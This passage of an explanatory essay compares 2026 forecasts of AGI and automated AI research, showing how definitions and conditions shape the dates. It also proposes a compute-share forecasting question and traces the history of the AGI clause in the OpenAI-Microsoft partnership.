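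Compute share could give people in jobs outside AI laboratories an earlier warning than benchmarks of their own work. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models do much worse at work unrelated to AI research than they could, because the best staff are working on automating research. If he is right, a benchmark of office work or shopkeeping might show little progress during that time while the laboratories' compute shares climbed, so low scores would not mean those jobs were safe.

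## How the choice of definition changes AGI timelines and decisions

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to 2050. The forecasters are often predicting different events under different conditions, so their dates don't necessarily conflict.

### What each forecast predicts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when a company developing AGI would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

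The group has updated its forecasts twice since then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) kept the same milestone but moved most of the dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) focused on a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

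OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it, but outsiders can't infer from a target how likely the company thinks it is to succeed.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system, which must, among other things, pass for human in conversation, do well on the mathematics section of a US university entrance exam and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question requires a longer conversation test and a robot that can assemble a model car.

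The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Date | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
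| Kokotajlo; Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | As above |
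| OpenAI | Current target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the institute's definition | 2050; 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

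Kokotajlo and Lifland's August forecasts are 26 months apart. Both men were predicting the same milestone under the same condition, so the whole gap comes from disagreement about progress. Their April forecasts were about two years apart, but some of that gap may come from different assumptions. AI Futures Project later said its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention.

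On Metaculus, the forecast dates for the two questions are more than four years apart, although both forecasts were taken on the same day and each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. Different people may have answered each question, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The robot requirement alone could account for much of it.

A change of definition can also reverse which of two forecasters has the shorter timeline. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but expected a later arrival for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

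Different definitions seem to explain only a small part of the gap between Kokotajlo's automated coder in 2027 and the institute's AGI in 2050. The two forecasts do describe different systems, since AI could replace software engineers without being able to replace lawyers. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the institute's definition. Lifland and colleagues give such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The remaining gap of around 20 years must be mostly disagreement about progress, though the institute's experts answered about six months earlier and had not seen METR's November assessment.

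The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and this condition makes the disagreement larger. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 under that assumption, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and that chance would reach 50% only after 2050.

How much the choice of definition changes an AGI timeline depends on how the forecaster expects AI to develop. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to produce all the other abilities quickly, so their dates for the superhuman researcher and the all-round expert are close together. A forecaster who expects AI to learn each occupation separately might put decades between the two dates.

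A simple model from the August update allows a more exact comparison. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until the automated coder arrives is then

months = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the number of months uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

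| Estimates | Automated coder arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months, while changing the estimate of present uplift delays it by almost two years. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, which comes from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. The study probably underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. His own forecast is earlier than May 2028 partly because, in the AI Futures Project's full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding.

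Disagreement about present conditions also explains the change in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. When they restricted their main model to simulations that matched the new figure, it gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028.

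These methods are not independent, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A forecasting question about compute share

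A forecast is most useful if people can later agree on whether it was right. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", its preferred term, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company credit for making a prediction at all, but has to restate it more precisely before anyone could prove it true or false. The compute-share definition ought to have an advantage here because it already contains a number. A forecasting question based on it might be:

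*Will AI researchers use more than half of the research compute at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI from October to December 2027?*

The question would need these rules:

| Issue | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Which laboratory | Any one of the three is enough |
| Which compute | Experiments and the running of AI researchers, in H100-hours, without final training runs or customer service |
| Who gets credit | Whoever decided that an experiment was worth running, with unclear cases credited to people |
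| Which months | The whole quarter, including any safety pauses |
| Who reports | An outside auditor with access to job logs, by 30 June 2028 |

The first rule affects the answer more than it might seem to. If each of three laboratories had a 20% chance of passing one half, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would pass would be 49%. The real figure would be lower because laboratories tend to advance together. A question about one named laboratory would be easier to interpret. The rules on compute and months are workable but require some arbitrary choices.

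The reporting rule is the weak point, because an audit may never appear. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory will pass one half. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratory would allow an audit if it had passed and a 5% chance if it hadn't, since a high share is better publicity. The chance of a published audit showing a share above one half is then 6% (0.3 × 0.2), and the chance of one showing a lower share is 3.5% (0.7 × 0.05).

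If the question resolves to "no" when there is no audit, she should forecast 6%. If it is cancelled instead, only the cases with an audit count, and she should forecast 63% (6/9.5). Her actual belief is 30% in both cases. The 6% forecast is low mostly because she is sceptical about disclosure, rather than about AI.

An auditor could make publication more likely by reporting only "yes" or "no". This would not give competitors the "roadmap" that Sam McCandlish worried about in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, and Anthropic's agreement with METR is a precedent for publishing a conclusion without the evidence. The question could name an evaluator already working inside a laboratory and be posted only after the laboratory agrees to let that evaluator answer. The question could then be resolved, though readers would have to trust the evaluator.

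Without such an agreement, forecasters could use a figure that a company already publishes. They could ask whether Anthropic will report that Claude led more than half of the company's AI research and development in December 2027. That question would be easy to resolve unless Anthropic stopped publishing the index, but the index measures work rather than compute, and Anthropic's own models do the rating.

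The rival milestones also have problems. Nobody can observe whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, because no company will have to choose. Metaculus's questions depend mostly on tests that outsiders could run, but one of these is playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which has little to do with why most people care about AGI.

### Whether reaching a milestone matters

A question about when AGI will arrive might not be worth asking, even if it could be resolved perfectly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effects. A technology affects the economy only when people adopt it, which requires new products, trained workers and reorganised companies. This took decades for electricity and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged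 less than 3% a year. Workers also adapt by moving to tasks that machines can't yet do, so a system that outperforms people at most of today's valuable work wouldn't necessarily put most people out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a system's abilities are distinct from the power people give it, so no level of ability automatically takes control away from humans. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage, because too many people know how to build these systems for the knowledge to stay in one place. People care about AGI because of its expected effects but define it by a system's properties, and the effects depend heavily on how society uses the system.

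The strongest reply is that automating AI research, unlike automating other work, may speed up further AI progress. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new tool, whereas an AI laboratory can start using its own model as soon as training ends, with staff who already know how it works. Cotra argues that better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She thinks that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

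How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose a laboratory now makes two years' worth of progress, at the historical rate, each year. Without feedback, ten years' worth would take it 60 months. If its rate doubled after every two years' worth, the five steps would take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about 23 months in total. If its rate rose by only 10% after each step, the total would be 50 months.

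The feedback could be weak if easy discoveries run out or compute for experiments is short. According to The Indian Express, METR found that much of the acceleration so far came from people using AI as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

The feedback reply justifies watching research automation more closely than, say, the automation of bookkeeping more convincingly than it justifies treating a particular day as a milestone. In both examples with feedback, progress speeds up gradually, and nothing special happens when AI researchers' share of compute passes one half. A person could expect superintelligence in 2028 and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no threshold deserves the name AGI. Their argument about slow adoption also applies to the rest of the economy, unless the resulting systems could do much of the work of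 adoption themselves.

A threshold can also matter because people have agreed to act when a system crosses it, even if nothing changes abruptly inside the laboratory. Anthropic has committed to further safety measures once it meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra notes that the company told prospective investors, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

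Different decisions therefore call for different forecasts. A government planning to retrain office workers would want something like the Forecasting Research Institute's date, while one deciding when to put inspectors in laboratories would want the date of the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an urgent industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make such a system safe and that China could probably steal the method for training it. thezvi recommends plans that would work whether or not the decisive events happen in 2027, which seems wise because the same group's methods give dates more than a year apart.

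### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had achieved AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, traces the history. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed $13 billion by 2023. In return, it received an exclusive commercial licence to OpenAI's models and a share of the revenue. OpenAI insisted on the exception for AGI to keep the technology, which it had promised would benefit all of humanity, from becoming one company's property.

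According to Huxiu, the contract never clearly defined AGI. This gave OpenAI's board a great deal of power, since it could have freed the company from its largest partner by declaring that AGI had been achieved. In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger of around $100 billion in profits. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes the figure as revenue, which would be a far easier test to meet because a company can take in $100 billion without making a profit. TechCrunch, like Huxiu, describes it as profit.

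OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20% and says the companies did not disclose the cap. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* lists the same terms.

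The list does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported this reading in September. He welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

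Under the old terms, his remark could have started an expensive dispute. About a week earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. The expert panel would have had to choose between these views without an agreed definition.

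A compute-share clause would have given the panel something to measure. As OpenAI's main cloud provider, Microsoft could have checked the total chip-hours against its bills, but it could not have told from them who chose each experiment. OpenAI would have held the records of those choices, and it stood to gain from a declaration. The companies would probably have argued about who deserved credit for experiments instead of what intelligence means.

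Fixed dates avoid both arguments because neither company can dispute them. They also remove the protection the clause was supposed to provide. If OpenAI builds its automated AI researcher by March 2028, Microsoft's licence will still run for more than four years, until the end of 2032.
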